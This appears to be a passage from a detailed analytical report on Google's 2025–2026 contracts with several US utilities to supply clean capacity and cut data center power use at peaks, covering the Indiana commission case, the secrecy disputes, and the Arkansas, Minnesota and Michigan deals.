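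Google's announcement did not name a data center in TVA's territory or give the size, length or price of its agreement with TVA. TVA sets its own rates and does not answer to state utility commissions, so it did not have to defend the deal in a public case like I&M's. Kearney (2025), in *Google agrees to curb power use for AI data centers*, reported both agreements and noted that data centers in some areas were asking for more electricity than the total supply.

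Power Magazine's *Google, I&M Strike Landmark Deal to Share Clean Capacity* reports that I&M, which belongs to American Electric Power, expects data centers to increase its peak demand by 8.3% a year from 2024 to 2034, which would more than double it. Google announced a $2 billion data center in Fort Wayne, Indiana, in April 2024, and I&M connected it that November, eight months before the two companies filed their contract. The contract therefore wasn't the reason the site first got power, though it may help I&M supply later phases.

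Most of what is public about the deal comes from the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *Order of the Commission*, which approved it on April 29, 2026. Indiana law requires the commission to review any special contract, a supply agreement that departs from the standard tariff for one customer. I&M asked for approval on July 30, 2025, and the commission held a hearing in December. Under the contract, Google gives I&M the right to count capacity from clean power plants and agrees to reduce the Fort Wayne site's power use when I&M asks.

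### Capacity from Google's clean-energy purchases

The transfer of capacity does not depend on Google's computing. PJM, the regional grid operator, requires each utility to secure enough accredited capacity for its customers' peak demand plus a reserve. A utility can buy this capacity in PJM's auction or show PJM every year that its own plants and contracts are sufficient. I&M uses the second option, known as the Fixed Resource Requirement.

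Google can help with this without owning power plants. It signs long-term contracts to buy electricity from clean-energy projects, and these can also give it the rights to the projects' capacity, according to Power Magazine. PJM runs an online exchange where companies can transfer these rights to one another. Once Google has transferred its rights to I&M, I&M can include the capacity in its annual plan. The amount grows each year until it reaches a target that I&M has not made public.

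Before each plan is due, Google tells I&M the name, location and expected accredited capacity of each project it proposes to use. I&M can accept a project, reject it or ask for more information. PJM's ratings then determine how many megawatts count. If Google buys the output of a 300 MW solar farm and PJM accredits 10% of it, Google can transfer only 30 MW, because solar power contributes little on a dark winter morning. If PJM later reduces the rating to 8%, the farm counts for only 24 MW and Google has to make up the other 6 MW.

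Google also bears the risk that a project opens late or delivers less than promised, and it pays any penalty that PJM imposes when a plant fails to perform. It must provide financial security so that I&M does not have to cover these costs. In exchange, Google receives a credit on its electricity bill but still pays the standard demand charges. I&M recovers the cost of the credit from its Indiana customers through a charge called the Resource Adequacy Rider.

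PJM's capacity auction for the year starting June 2026 cleared at $329.17 per megawatt-day, 22% more than the year before. At that price, 1 MW costs about $120,000 a year and 100 MW about $12 million. I&M does not buy most of its capacity in that auction, but the price gives an idea of what Google's contribution could be worth.

How much the wider grid gains is less clear. If Google transfers capacity from an existing wind farm, I&M has more capacity, but another buyer in PJM may have less. Only new plants add to the total. I&M says the arrangement supports the development of carbon-free energy, and the clause on late projects suggests that Google may use some that are still under construction. When I&M filed the contract, the Fort Wayne public radio station WBOI (2025) pointed out that the documents did not define "clean capacity". I&M was still treating the definition as confidential when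 the commission ruled.

### Two programs for cutting power

Google's demand-response commitments also come in two forms. Under a custom program called the Peak Shaving Service, I&M can ask for a cut in power use at its discretion, within limits on when and how often. This program begins in a specified PJM delivery year (June to May) and has easier compliance rules in its first year. The other program follows PJM's rules for emergency demand response and applies from the start of the contract.

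The difference matters because the year's highest demand doesn't always cause an emergency. On a hot afternoon, PJM may have plenty of plants running while I&M's demand reaches the level that will determine its costs. The custom program lets I&M request a cut on such a day. The emergency program is for grid emergencies, which may happen when I&M's own demand is unremarkable.

I&M redacted the figures that would show how demanding either program is, including the size of the cut, how much notice Google gets, how often I&M can interrupt it and how Google's credit is calculated. Notice is especially important because Google's earlier tools planned computing a day ahead. Google could probably use the same approach at Fort Wayne if it had a day's notice, but with an hour's notice it would need to pause or slow jobs already running, as Emerald AI did in Phoenix and London.

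Indiana Michigan Power's (I&M's) ordinary programs suggest how such arrangements work, although Google's terms may differ. I&M's *Legal Notice* (2026) announces an update to the standard emergency program that adds tests of customers' ability to cut their load and charges for failing them. I&M also adjusts that program's credit according to PJM's auction price. A separate voluntary program already lets I&M request cuts from businesses at its discretion. Dan Mellinger, an engineer who testified for the consumer group Citizens Action Coalition, thought Google's custom program appeared more robust than I&M's existing ones. It requires actual load reductions and sets a higher standard for compliance.

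The contract bars Google from joining any third-party demand-response program. Such programs usually belong to companies that combine power reductions from many customers and sell them in the wholesale market. If Google sold the same 50 MW reduction to both I&M and one of these companies, grid planners might count on 100 MW and receive only 50.

Indiana restricts these companies. According to Citizens Action Coalition's *Citizen Power* (2026), earlier commission orders allow Indiana customers to offer demand response only through their utilities, and require those customers to give the utility part of what they earn. The coalition and the Midwest Renewable Energy Association sued the commissioners in federal court in March 2026, arguing that the orders unconstitutionally protect the utilities from competition. While the restriction lasts, Indiana has no rival offer to compare with Google's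 credits.

### How a cut at peak saves the utility money

PJM bases a utility's capacity obligation on its customers' demand at peak times. The real figures for the Fort Wayne site are confidential, but suppose it draws 500 MW, and Google cuts 50 MW at the peak and transfers 100 MW of accredited capacity. Leaving reserves aside, I&M has to cover 450 MW for the site. Google's transfer covers 100 MW, and I&M must build or buy the remaining 350 MW.

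The two demand-response programs reduce I&M's costs in different ways. Under one, a commitment that meets PJM's emergency rules can count toward the capacity I&M must show, much as a power plant does. The other, peak shaving, lowers the demand PJM uses to calculate that requirement. At the 2026–27 auction price, avoiding 50 MW of capacity would be worth about $6 million a year, or somewhat more with reserves included.

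A cut at the right time also reduces I&M's transmission bill, because utilities share the cost of PJM's high-voltage lines largely according to their demand at peak. This saving is partly a transfer, since the existing lines still have to be paid for and other utilities pay more when I&M's share falls. The region saves only if lower peaks allow it to avoid building new lines.

I&M gets these savings only if it asks for the cut during the season's peak, and it can't be sure which afternoon that is until the season is over. It may have to call several cuts to catch one peak, and if the contract allows only a few, it could use them up before the hottest day. The number of cuts allowed is therefore as important as the number of megawatts, and I&M has kept both secret.

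Even with Google's contract, Indiana Michigan Power (I&M) is planning large new power plants. In April 2026, it asked the commission for permission to buy the 918 MW Sycamore gas plant, and in July for permission to build a 1,520 MW gas plant at Rockport. Citizens Action Coalition had estimated in November 2025 that I&M's plan to add generation for Amazon's and Google's data centers would cost more than $7 billion. Earthjustice's *Indiana Utility I&M Proposes More Than $7 Billion Generation Plan* reports the coalition's complaint that state politicians had promised the data centers would be assigned 80% of the costs, but the plan did not do so. Google's contract may reduce the amount of new generation I&M needs, but the public record doesn't show by how much.

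### The dispute over the cut and the penalty

None of the parties in the case opposed the contract outright. Indiana's Office of Utility Consumer Counselor, which represents customers before the commission, recommended approval with extra reporting, and Citizens Action Coalition recommended approval with many more conditions. Mellinger called Google's willingness to commit for several years "a significant and commendable precedent", but doubted that the terms protected other customers well enough.

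Mellinger's most basic objection was that the required cut was only a small percentage of the site's total load. Even when Google made the full cut, the data center would still add a great deal to I&M's peak. Mellinger also thought the cut might be too small to relieve the system much in an extreme event. I&M had not analyzed what would happen if such a large load grew quickly or failed to cut its power use when the grid was under stress.

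The cut still has value despite these objections, because a 50 MW reduction saves the same amount of capacity at a 500 MW data center as at a 100 MW factory. But the objections limit the broader claim that demand response lets a utility serve AI data centers without much new generation.

A utility that relies on a single customer risks losing the entire promised reduction at once. In a program with many participants, it can expect some to fail and plan for that. If 100 factories each promise to cut half a megawatt and ten don't respond, the utility still gets 45 MW. If one data center promises 50 MW and its software fails, the utility may get nothing. Mellinger argued that the rules for Google should therefore be stricter than those for a program with many customers.

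Mellinger considered the penalty for failing to cut power use modest compared with what a failure could cost I&M in PJM's markets. Mellinger asked the commission to make I&M increase the penalty, and suggested comparing it with the price of replacement capacity and PJM's penalties for power plants that don't perform. I&M's regulatory manager, Caleb Loveman, replied that the penalty was already adequate. Loveman also considered the comparison with power plants inappropriate, because PJM would not penalize I&M if Google failed to respond under the custom program.

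Loveman was right about PJM's penalties, but they are only part of the possible cost. If Google fails to cut its power use during the hour that sets the peak, I&M's demand and future obligations will both be higher. In the example above, the utility would lose about $6 million in capacity savings for a year. A $1 million penalty would leave customers to absorb most of that loss. The penalty should therefore be compared with the cost of replacement capacity, as Mellinger had also proposed. The commission's order gives no public figures for either amount.

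The evidence on benefits had a similar gap. I&M declined the coalition's request for an analysis of how the contract would affect customers' bills, and acknowledged that it had not calculated the savings from the custom program. Mellinger argued that without those numbers, the commission could not tell whether Google's credits exceeded the costs the utility would avoid. For example, if a cut in Google's power use saved $6 million, other customers would gain if the credit were $4 million but lose if it were $8 million, even if Google responded perfectly every time.

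The best evidence that the credits are reasonable comes from the consumer counselor's office. Its analyst, Kaleb Lantrip, had access to the unredacted contract and raised no concerns about how the parties valued the capacity or the demand response. But Lantrip noted that I&M had not given a specific answer about the cost to customers, and asked the utility to report how often and for how long it curtailed Google, and what payments each event involved, so that others could compare costs and benefits. I&M agreed to report the number and hours of curtailments confidentially, but refused to do the comparison.

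### What the commission decided

Three members of the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission voted to approve the contract, one was absent and one did not participate. The commission concluded that Google's capacity and demand response would meaningfully reduce the generation I&M needed over the long term. It also found that lower peaks would benefit all customers and accepted I&M's argument that the penalty was adequate.

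The commission concluded that Google bears all the incremental costs and risks of the capacity transfer. That is a fair description of the risk that a clean-energy project fails to deliver. It does not mean that the capacity is free for other customers, who help to pay for Google's credits through their bills. The risks of demand response are more evenly divided:

| What could go wrong | Who bears the cost |
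|---|---|
| A clean-energy project opens late or supplies too little capacity | Google |
| PJM reduces a project's accredited capacity | Google |
| PJM penalizes a project for failing to perform | Google |
| Google fails to cut power at the peak | Google, up to the penalty; I&M's customers could bear the rest |
| Google performs, but its credits exceed what I&M saves | I&M's Indiana customers |

The finding that everyone benefits relies on the general case for reducing peak demand, which is sound but does not show that this contract pays Google the right amount. The commission ordered I&M to submit workpapers on the capacity costs and demand-response activity when it seeks to recover the credits, which should let the commission check them. Indiana law also lets the commission revoke its approval or change its orders.

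I&M must get the commission's approval for any material change to the contract, but it only has to file a notice for technical changes that follow routine amendments to PJM's rules. These terms were close to what I&M had proposed, and they give the coalition a chance to object if the utility treats an important change as routine.

The coalition had also wanted the commission to require similar demand response from other large new customers. Loveman objected that some might be unable to meet the terms, which could discourage them from coming to Indiana. The commission refused because the case concerned one utility and one customer. It did not decide whether such a requirement would be a good idea. For now, I&M's other data center customers can negotiate their own terms or offer no flexibility.

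Other states have focused on making data centers pay for the equipment that serves them. In July 2025, Ohio's regulator approved a rule under which data centers larger than 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less. Power Magazine suggested that the Indiana contract could become another model, since Google also contributes capacity of its own. Utilities and regulators elsewhere cannot see the contract's main terms, so they would find it hard to copy.

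### The secret terms

The commission, the consumer counselor and the coalition all received the full contract, but the public version left out most of the numbers. I&M released some more information during the case. By the time of the ruling, it was still asking the commission to keep the following confidential:

- the size of Google's load and the duration of the contract
- how I&M calculates the bill credits
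- how much clean capacity Google will transfer, and what "clean capacity" means
- the demand-response services Google will provide and how much load it can cut
- how Google performs when I&M calls for a cut
- the name of the company, set up for the purpose, through which Google signed the contract

Mellinger argued that planners across the region needed this information because data centers were driving an unprecedented rise in demand. The coalition asked for an annual public summary of Google's performance and the resulting savings. It also wanted I&M to publish the demand-response terms without Google's name, so that other utilities could use them as a model. Loveman answered that removing the name would achieve nothing because everyone knew the customer was Google, and that publishing the terms would weaken I&M in future negotiations and help competing utilities. A Google vice president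 of engineering filed a sworn statement supporting secrecy.

The commission was not persuaded. Indiana's public-records law presumes that people may see government records, and the party that wants secrecy has to justify it. In a 2004 case involving the telephone company Indiana Bell, the state's Court of Appeals upheld a commission decision that read the exception for trade secrets narrowly. Under the test the commission used there, commercial information other than traditional trade secrets such as formulas can stay confidential only if disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm or make similar information difficult to obtain in future.

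I&M had offered broad claims and few details, so the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission found that it could not tell whether disclosure would seriously harm Google or discourage other customers from signing similar contracts. It added that general contract terms like these typically do not qualify as trade secrets. That seems right for terms such as the contract's length. I&M has a better argument for withholding the credit calculation, because the next data center to negotiate with it could use Google's price as a starting point.

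But the commission kept the terms confidential and opened a separate case, subdocket 46276 S1, in which I&M could submit more evidence. The terms would stay confidential until it decided that case. The public therefore knew that the commission had found the contract just and reasonable, but not how much power it covered or how long it would last. When Google said in March 2026 that its contracts with five utilities covered 1 GW, outsiders could not tell how much of this came from Fort Wayne.

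The outcome could affect other deals, including Google's. In spring 2026 two more Indiana utilities, AES Indiana and NIPSCO, asked the commission to approve arrangements to supply Google data centers. AES Indiana plans to serve an initial 390 MW in Monrovia with 460 MW of batteries and 130 MW of solar power. NIPSCO plans to use 342 MW of batteries and an undisclosed amount of purchased power for a site in Michigan City. The coalition complained that NIPSCO had kept the size of the load and the price secret.

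### The subdocket and the record of curtailments

The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *Weekly Filings Report* (2026) lists the order that opened the new case on April 30. The following week's report shows that lawyers for I&M, the consumer counselor and the coalition had all entered the case by May 7. The reports list nothing further in the subdocket from May 11 to July 10. However, they do not include every ruling, and they omit even the April 29 order that approved the contract, so the lack of later entries does not prove that the question was still open in July.

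I&M could not call on Google under the contract during the winter of 2025–26, because the agreement took effect only when the commission approved it. The emergency program started upon approval, but the custom program could not start until its specified delivery year. The April order therefore contains no evidence of how Google performs. I&M will record the number and hours of any curtailments in later workpapers, but it has agreed to provide those details only in confidence. Unless the commission rules otherwise in the subdocket, Google could fail to make a required cut without the public finding out.

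The public learned how another Indiana data center cut its grid use that winter because the state's environmental agency published a filing, which the Citizens Action Coalition found. During Winter Storm Fern, Amazon had to reduce the power its New Carlisle campus took from the grid by 50 MW from 6 am to 11 am on January 27, 2026. It met the request by running backup diesel generators, which exposed people nearby to exhaust, and the cold caused the pollution controls on five of the generators to malfunction.

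## March 2026: three more utilities and a total of 1 gigawatt

On March 19, 2026, Google announced that contracts with Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and the Michigan utility DTE Energy had brought its demand response to 1 GW in total. Google did not say how much each of the five utilities would get. Terrell wrote that the company had "integrated" the gigawatt into its long-term energy contracts, while Kearney reported that some of Google's data centers would provide up to 1 GW.

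Google's reason for offering the cuts had also changed. In Omaha and the earlier trials, Google reduced power use at data centers already connected to the grid. Terrell describes demand response in the three new contracts as a way to connect new data centers sooner, while utilities build clean generation and storage.

Suppose a 500 MW data center will be ready in two years, but the power plant meant to serve it will take four. Until then, the utility has only 400 MW to spare when demand peaks. Normally it would make the data center wait or limit it to 400 MW until the plant opens. If Google agrees to cut its use by 100 MW during peaks, the utility can connect the whole site two years before the plant opens.

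If Google then fails to cut its power use, it does more harm than it would have in Omaha, because the utility has taken on demand it cannot meet at the peak without that cut. More utilities may soon face this choice. The consultancy Grid Strategies expects US electricity demand to grow by 32% in five years, with data centers causing more than half of the increase (Camacho, 2026, *Google boosts grid flexibility in South and Midwest*).

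### West Memphis, Arkansas

In September 2025, Entergy Arkansas and Google asked the Arkansas Public Service Commission to approve their contract, according to Talk Business & Politics' *Entergy Arkansas, Google seek PSC approval for West Memphis data center agreement* (2025). The data center, Google's first in the state, is to occupy 1,100 acres near West Memphis as part of a $4 billion investment. The commission approved the contract after its staff and the state's attorney general reviewed the full text, according to Entergy Arkansas' *Generating Arkansas Jobs Act facts*. The utility keeps the commercial terms confidential.

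Entergy has published very little about the demand response. In a March 2026 fact sheet, Entergy (2026) lists a program to reduce the data center's power use during peak hours, but does not give its size, the number of hours or any penalty. The contract also supports Arkansas Cypress, a new plant in Jefferson County with 600 MW of solar power and 350 MW of batteries. After dark, Entergy would have to rely on the batteries, its other plants and cuts in Google's power use.

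More details came out in August 2026, after a resident, Jessica Kivell, obtained documents from the commission through a public-records request and shared them with the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette*, which had sued unsuccessfully for the contract. According to a commission memo described in Axios' *Google will pay $716M for data center power* (2026), service starts in February 2027 and the site reaches 600 MW in October 2029. Entergy therefore had no Google load to curtail in 2026. If the finished site could cut its power by 25%, as the Phoenix cluster did, it would free 150 MW. In 2027 it would free much less, because it would not yet be using the full 600 MW.

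A start in February 2027 would come 17 months after the companies sought approval, compared with the typical wait of three to seven years that Brancucci and colleagues describe. Demand response may have shortened the wait, but Google is also paying for new generation and $190 million of transmission upgrades, and Entergy has not said how much time each saved.

The newspaper and the utility disagree about the size of Google's other payments. The newspaper added $443 million in accelerated payments to $83 million in minimum demand payments and reported $526 million, about a third of the cost of building Arkansas Cypress. Entergy Arkansas replied that the $83 million is due every year for 20 years, which brings the total to about $2.1 billion. Entergy's reading is more plausible because $83 million a year comes to about $138,000 per megawatt for a 600 MW site, close to the $120,000 a year that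 a megawatt of capacity costs in PJM's latest auction. A single payment spread over 20 years would come to about $7,000 per megawatt each year.

Entergy Arkansas says other customers are already helping to finance the Arkansas Cypress plant during construction, with a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours paying about $1.76. Google is to take over the cost of the plant once Google begins taking service, so a delay at the data center could leave other customers paying for longer.

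### Hermantown, Minnesota

The Minnesota contract is easier to examine because the utility filed a redacted copy with the state's Public Utilities Commission on March 26, a week after Google's announcement. Minnesota Power's *Petition for Approval of an Electric Service Agreement* (2026) shows that the utility signed the contract on February 25 with Harmony Group, a Google subsidiary. The contract runs for at least 15 years and covers a new data center in Hermantown, just outside Duluth. To serve the site, Minnesota Power plans to add 300 MW of wind power and 400 MW of batteries. It must put these projects out to bid and submit them to the commission separately.

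The utility redacted the data center's size but disclosed that it had matched Google's expected demand with one of the growth scenarios in its long-term plan, which range from 500 to 1,500 MW.

The demand-response clause is loose. Google agrees to work with Minnesota Power to provide an increasing amount of demand response, with a target of "up to" a number of megawatts by a date, both of which the utility redacted. The contract measures the target in Zonal Resource Credits, the units in which the grid operator MISO counts accredited capacity. The companies have not yet settled how Google will earn these credits and have several years (the exact number is also redacted) to agree on a method in good faith. The public text contains no minimum amount and no penalty for missing the target.

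The Minnesota contract also doesn't require Google to earn the credits by slowing its computers, although Terrell's announcement describes the 1 GW as an ability to limit or shift machine-learning work. If Minnesota Power agrees, Google can replace demand response with "an alternative product, program, or mechanism" worth the same number of credits. Google could perhaps pay other customers to use less power, or supply capacity from a battery.

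The choice of method may matter at Hermantown because of the work planned there. Minnesota Power expects the data center to support Google Workspace, Search, YouTube and Maps. Google can postpone some YouTube processing, but it counts Search and Maps among the services that limit its flexibility. The petition does not say how much machine learning will run at the site.

Minnesota Power described its contract with Google more cautiously than Google did. When it announced the contract in early March, it said only that the two companies planned to explore demand flexibility (T&D World, *Minnesota Power Reaches Agreement to Serve Planned Google Data Center*, 2026). A week later, one of its vice presidents presented the contract to the Hermantown City Council. The slides (Frederickson, *Minnesota Power Update*, 2026) list the wind power, the batteries and Google's contributions to energy-efficiency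 programs, but not demand response. Three days after that meeting, Google counted the contract toward its 1-gigawatt total.

In the petition, however, Minnesota Power relies on Google's demand response, along with the wind and batteries, to show that it can cover the data center's full demand plus a reserve. It uses the same mix to estimate that existing customers will save $600 million to $800 million over 15 years. If Google provided less than the target, the utility would need other capacity and the savings could shrink. Customers have some protection, because Minnesota Power can add a surcharge to Google's bill if the revenue from Google does not cover the cost of serving it.

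These plans do not fit well with Terrell's description of demand response as a bridge, which would matter most in the early years and less once the new plants were running. At Hermantown, Google's contribution is supposed to grow, partly because a half-empty data center has little to cut, and Minnesota Power still counts on it when the data center reaches full demand. The utility appears to be treating demand response as a lasting substitute for some generation, which makes the missing details more important.

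Google will also get a discount on its demand charges: 30% for three years, 15% in the fourth and 5% in the fifth. This is a standard incentive for new businesses, unlike the bill credits in Indiana, which pay Google for capacity and demand response.

The contract takes effect only if the state commission approves it. The commission invited public comments until August 28, 2026, and planned to decide at a later meeting, according to the Minnesota PUC's *Data centers*.

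Google also needed the city's permission, and many residents objected. Protesters chanted for two hours at a council meeting on October 26, and the city postponed the vote. On October 30 the council unanimously approved the development agreement and a special use permit, according to MPR News' *Hermantown approves controversial Google Data Center during late night meeting* (2026). By then Google had dropped a request for up to $80 million in tax breaks and reduced the project from four buildings to three, which might leave the site with less power use to cut. Three lawsuits were still pending, over the environmental review, the zoning changes and the ownership of the land. If the project fails in Hermantown, the contract lets the companies agree on another location in Minnesota Power's territory.

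### How much of the gigawatt was available

Michigan's contribution, 350 MW, is the only one with a confirmed public figure. If the total is exactly 1 GW, the other four utilities together contribute about 650 MW. Google's *Powering our data centers the right way* now gives the total as "over 1 GW", so their share could be slightly larger.

| Utility | Data center | Demand response | Position in 2026 |
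|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana Michigan Power | Fort Wayne, Indiana | Confidential | Connected; contract approved April 29 |
| Tennessee Valley Authority | Not named | Not published | Unknown |
| Entergy Arkansas | West Memphis, Arkansas | Not published | Service due to start in February 2027 |
| Minnesota Power | Hermantown, Minnesota | A target, size redacted | Not built; lawsuits pending |
| DTE Energy | Michigan | 350 MW | Not built |

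On the day of the announcement, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) was the only one of the five utilities that could have called on Google to reduce demand under these contracts. Indiana's regulator had not yet approved the Fort Wayne contract, and the other three data centers were not taking service. Google had announced its plans for the Michigan site only two days earlier, along with 2.7 GW of new resources to supply the grid there (Conkling, 2026, *Scaling clean energy and reliability in Michigan*).

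From April 29, Indiana Michigan Power could call on the Fort Wayne data center to cut its load in a grid emergency. The two utilities together still had less than 650 MW available, because part of that amount is in Arkansas and Minnesota. If those two states together account for more than 150 MW, most of the gigawatt was unavailable throughout 2026. That seems likely, because West Memphis alone is to draw 600 MW and, according to Mellinger's testimony in the Indiana case, the cut required at Fort Wayne is only a small percentage of the site's load.

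A promise of future cuts can still help a utility today. Entergy has to decide now which plants it will need in 2029, and a dependable promise from Google could let it build less. The Michigan figure and the Minnesota target are both useful for planning, although a planner should give much less weight to a target than to a fixed obligation. Google's total appears to add the two together, which hides that difference.

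Terrell writes that there are limits to how flexible any one data center can be and that demand response will be available only at certain locations. At those locations, it covers only some of the machine-learning work. A utility therefore can't assume that Google will offer to cut power use at a new data center.

### Compared with Google's electricity use

Google's data centers used about 30.8 million MWh worldwide in 2024, according to its 2025 environmental report. That is an average of 3.5 GW, so 1 GW of cuts would be more than a quarter of that. The actual share will be smaller, because much of the gigawatt comes from data centers that were not running in 2024, and Google will be using far more electricity by the time they can deliver the cuts.

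The contracts are small compared with national data center demand. US data centers drew 64.4 GW in 2025 and could draw 183 GW by 2030, according to forecasts in *Data centers’ AI boom spurs new natural gas power plans* (Singerman, 2026). One gigawatt is about 1.6% of the 2025 figure and 0.5% of the 2030 figure. It also looks small beside the nearly 35 GW of clean energy that Google agreed to buy between 2010 and 2025. But at the 10% accreditation in the earlier Indiana example, a utility would need 10 GW of solar to match the dependable capacity of 1 GW of reliable cuts.

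### Paying other customers to use less

Google has not named a sixth utility for which it will cut its own data centers' power use. In April 2026, Xcel Energy filed a contract to supply a Google data center in Pine Island, Minnesota, but the Minnesota PUC does not mention demand response in its summary of the case.

Google's newer demand-response deals pay other people to use less power. In June 2026, it agreed to fund a 100 MW virtual power plant in PJM, run by Voltus. A virtual power plant is a network of homes and businesses whose electricity use an operator can control through software. On October 22, Google and Voltus raised their goal to 1 GW (Howland, 2026, *Google supersizes PJM virtual power plant to more than 1 GW*).

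Unlike the first gigawatt, this second one does not depend on Google's computing. It is a goal that Voltus has yet to reach. In *Google plans big virtual power plant in energy-strapped PJM grid*, St. John (2026) quotes Voltus's chief executive, Dana Guernsey, as saying that the original 100 MW was "always the first bite". PJM expects data centers and other large customers to add 30 to 34 GW of demand by the early 2030s, so the full gigawatt would cover only about 3% of the increase.

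Google's global head of data center energy said in *Google to fund 100-MW virtual power plant in PJM* (Lutz, 2026) that the company can slow its own computing but often finds it faster and cheaper to pay other customers to shift their use. That makes sense if a factory or an electric-car owner loses less by waiting than Google loses by slowing its chips. The grid benefits just as much from a megawatt cut elsewhere if the cut is in the right area and would not have happened anyway. Many businesses in PJM already sell demand response, which earned $523.6 million there in 2025, and signing up a factory that already takes part would add nothing.

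Google is funding a similar program in California with the utility Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), which announced it in September 2026. *Google bankrolls PG&E virtual power plant* (Martucci, 2026) reports that PG&E aims to enroll tens of thousands of new and existing devices, and that the utility describes the program as a proof of concept for privately funded capacity. In Minnesota, an "alternative product" could let Google meet its Hermantown target in much the same way.

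## March to November 2026: the Michigan contract is contested

More than a third of the gigawatt of demand response that Google announced in March 2026 is supposed to come from one data center near the Detroit airport. The site, in Van Buren Township, would draw 1 GW at full load and could cut 350 MW of that when the grid is under stress. Residents had known the plan as "Project Cannoli" for weeks before Google identified itself as the customer, according to Michigan Public's *Google revealed as company behind hyperscale data center "Project Cannoli"* (2026). On March 17, the local utility, DTE Energy, asked the Michigan Public Service Commission to approve two contracts with Google in case U-22058. DTE expects to start serving the data center in December 2027 and to supply its full load a year later, according to Planet Detroit.

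DTE's previous data center deal had caused an outcry. In December 2025 the commission approved contracts for a 1.4 GW site in Saline Township, to be used by Oracle and OpenAI, through a fast-track procedure that gave consumer and environmental groups no chance to file testimony. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, asked the commission to reopen that case. Google promised Nessel a contested case for Van Buren Township, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel on Newly Announced Google Data Center Proposal* (2026). In a contested case, other parties can demand documents, file testimony and cross-examine witnesses. The Van Buren Township case was Michigan's first contested case for a data center of this size.

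### The two contracts

Under the first contract, the primary supply agreement, DTE sells Google electricity at its standard industrial rate until December 2047. DTE Energy's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a summary for investors, adds that Google must pay minimum monthly charges, and a termination fee if it leaves early. Under the second, the clean capacity accelerator agreement, DTE will install and operate new renewable generation and storage at Google's cost. Google will also give DTE about 300 MW of accredited capacity, free of charge, in the part of the MISO grid that covers most of Michigan's Lower Peninsula. Google's parent company, Alphabet, provides credit support for both contracts.

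The second contract follows Google's Clean Transition Tariff model, which dates from 2024. Regulators are often reluctant to let a utility buy power from an expensive or unproven technology, because all the utility's customers would share the cost. Under the tariff, one large customer pays the extra cost and the power goes to the grid. Latitude Media reports that Google has approval to use it for two geothermal deals in Nevada, with Fervo and Ormat. Google's contract with Xcel Energy for Pine Island, Minnesota, has a similar structure and includes 300 MW of long-duration storage. The Michigan deal is the first of this kind to include demand response. It is also less experimental than the others, since most of the money will go to solar farms and ordinary batteries.

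The arrangement differs from Google's contract in Indiana, where Google transfers capacity from clean-energy projects and receives a bill credit. In Michigan, DTE will run most of the new equipment, so DTE has to get it built on time.

Google describes the whole package as 2.7 GW of new resources. That total combines five things that would help by very different amounts during a shortage:

| Resource | Size | Help at a peak |
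|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1,600 MW | Little on a winter evening |
| Four-hour batteries | 400 MW | Full output for four hours |
| Long-duration storage | 50 MW | Small, but lasts longer |
| Capacity supplied by Google | About 300 MW | Already adjusted for reliability |
| Demand response | 350 MW | Depends on when and for how long DTE can call on it |

Reports disagree about the amount of storage because DTE gave two figures. Its March press statement gave a maximum of 450 MW, which matches the batteries and long-duration storage listed in TechCrunch's *Google's data center power playbook comes into focus* and makes the five parts add up to 2,700 MW. DTE's summary for investors gives a maximum of 480 MW, and so does its filing with the commission, according to Argus Media's *Google, DTE deal hints at new power framework* (2026). The contract limit is therefore 480 MW, and the companies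 probably planned for 450 MW in March.

Michigan Public took Google's announcement to mean that the company would supply more power than it needed, but this is true only when the equipment is at maximum output. A 1 GW data center running constantly would use 8.76 million MWh a year. If the solar farms average a fifth of their maximum output, they will generate about 2.8 million MWh a year, roughly a third of what the data center would use. Much of the rest would come from DTE's other plants, and DTE currently gets about two-thirds of its electricity from coal and gas.

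### What a 350 MW cut would involve

A Google spokesperson confirmed the 350 MW figure to Latitude Media, and DTE used it in an investor presentation. The companies have said much less about how the cuts will work. DTE described them in March as a way to reduce load on "peak event days". Its investor summary of the contracts does not mention demand response. Neither company's announcement gave the number of hours, the notice Google would get, any credit it would earn or the penalty for failing to cut its power use. DTE has released both contracts with passages removed. BamSEC's *DTE Energy Company* shows that in its securities filings DTE justified the omissions by calling the missing material both unimportant to investors and confidential.

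The cut is large for a single site, at 35% of full load, compared with the 25% cut in chip power that Emerald AI achieved in Phoenix. Based on Mughees and colleagues' estimate of idle power, Google would have to pause about 45% of the data center's computing. It could do that if the site mostly trains models or runs batch jobs. If live services take up more than about 55% of the computing, Google would also have to slow some of them or send their users to another site.

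As at West Memphis, Google could not provide the full amount at first. If the site were drawing 500 MW in mid-2028, a 350 MW cut would remove 70% of its power. A fixed percentage cut would be easier for Google to deliver while the site is growing, but it would free fewer megawatts for DTE.

As in Indiana, the utility could either register the cuts as capacity, in this case under MISO's rules, or use them to lower its own peak. DTE's brief description fits both methods. With either method, DTE would need capacity for 650 MW at the site instead of 1,000 MW, leaving reserves aside.

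The length of each cut matters especially here because the batteries also run down. Suppose supplies are short for ten hours on a winter night, when the solar farms produce nothing. Without a cut, the data center would use 1,000 MW. The capacity supplied by Google covers 300 MW. The four-hour batteries hold 1,600 MWh, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Michigan approves 1,332MW of BESS with 332MW supporting Oracle data centre*, so they can average 160 MW over ten hours. The long-duration storage adds 50 MW if it lasts all night. If Google can also hold its 350 MW cut for ten hours, DTE needs another 140 MW from its other plants. If the contract allows only four hours, the cut averages 140 MW over the ten hours and DTE needs 350 MW from those plants.

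### Will DTE have enough capacity?

Shannon Fisk, a lawyer at Earthjustice who represented the Sierra Club in the case, told Planet Detroit that the data center would probably need another 200 MW of capacity because renewable power is intermittent. DTE replied that it had identified the resources it needed to serve the site reliably without compromising service to existing customers.

DTE's figures support Fisk on the main point. Utility Dive reports that the investor presentation lists about 700 MW of "longer-term generation" that DTE has yet to identify, in addition to the renewables, storage and demand response. DTE's chief executive, Joi Harris, said meeting Google's needs could require roughly $5 billion of investment in generation and storage through 2032. Google expects to reach full load in 2028, so DTE may rely on the cuts most heavily from 2028 to 2032. The Michigan contract fits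 Terrell's description of demand response as a bridge better than the Hermantown contract does.

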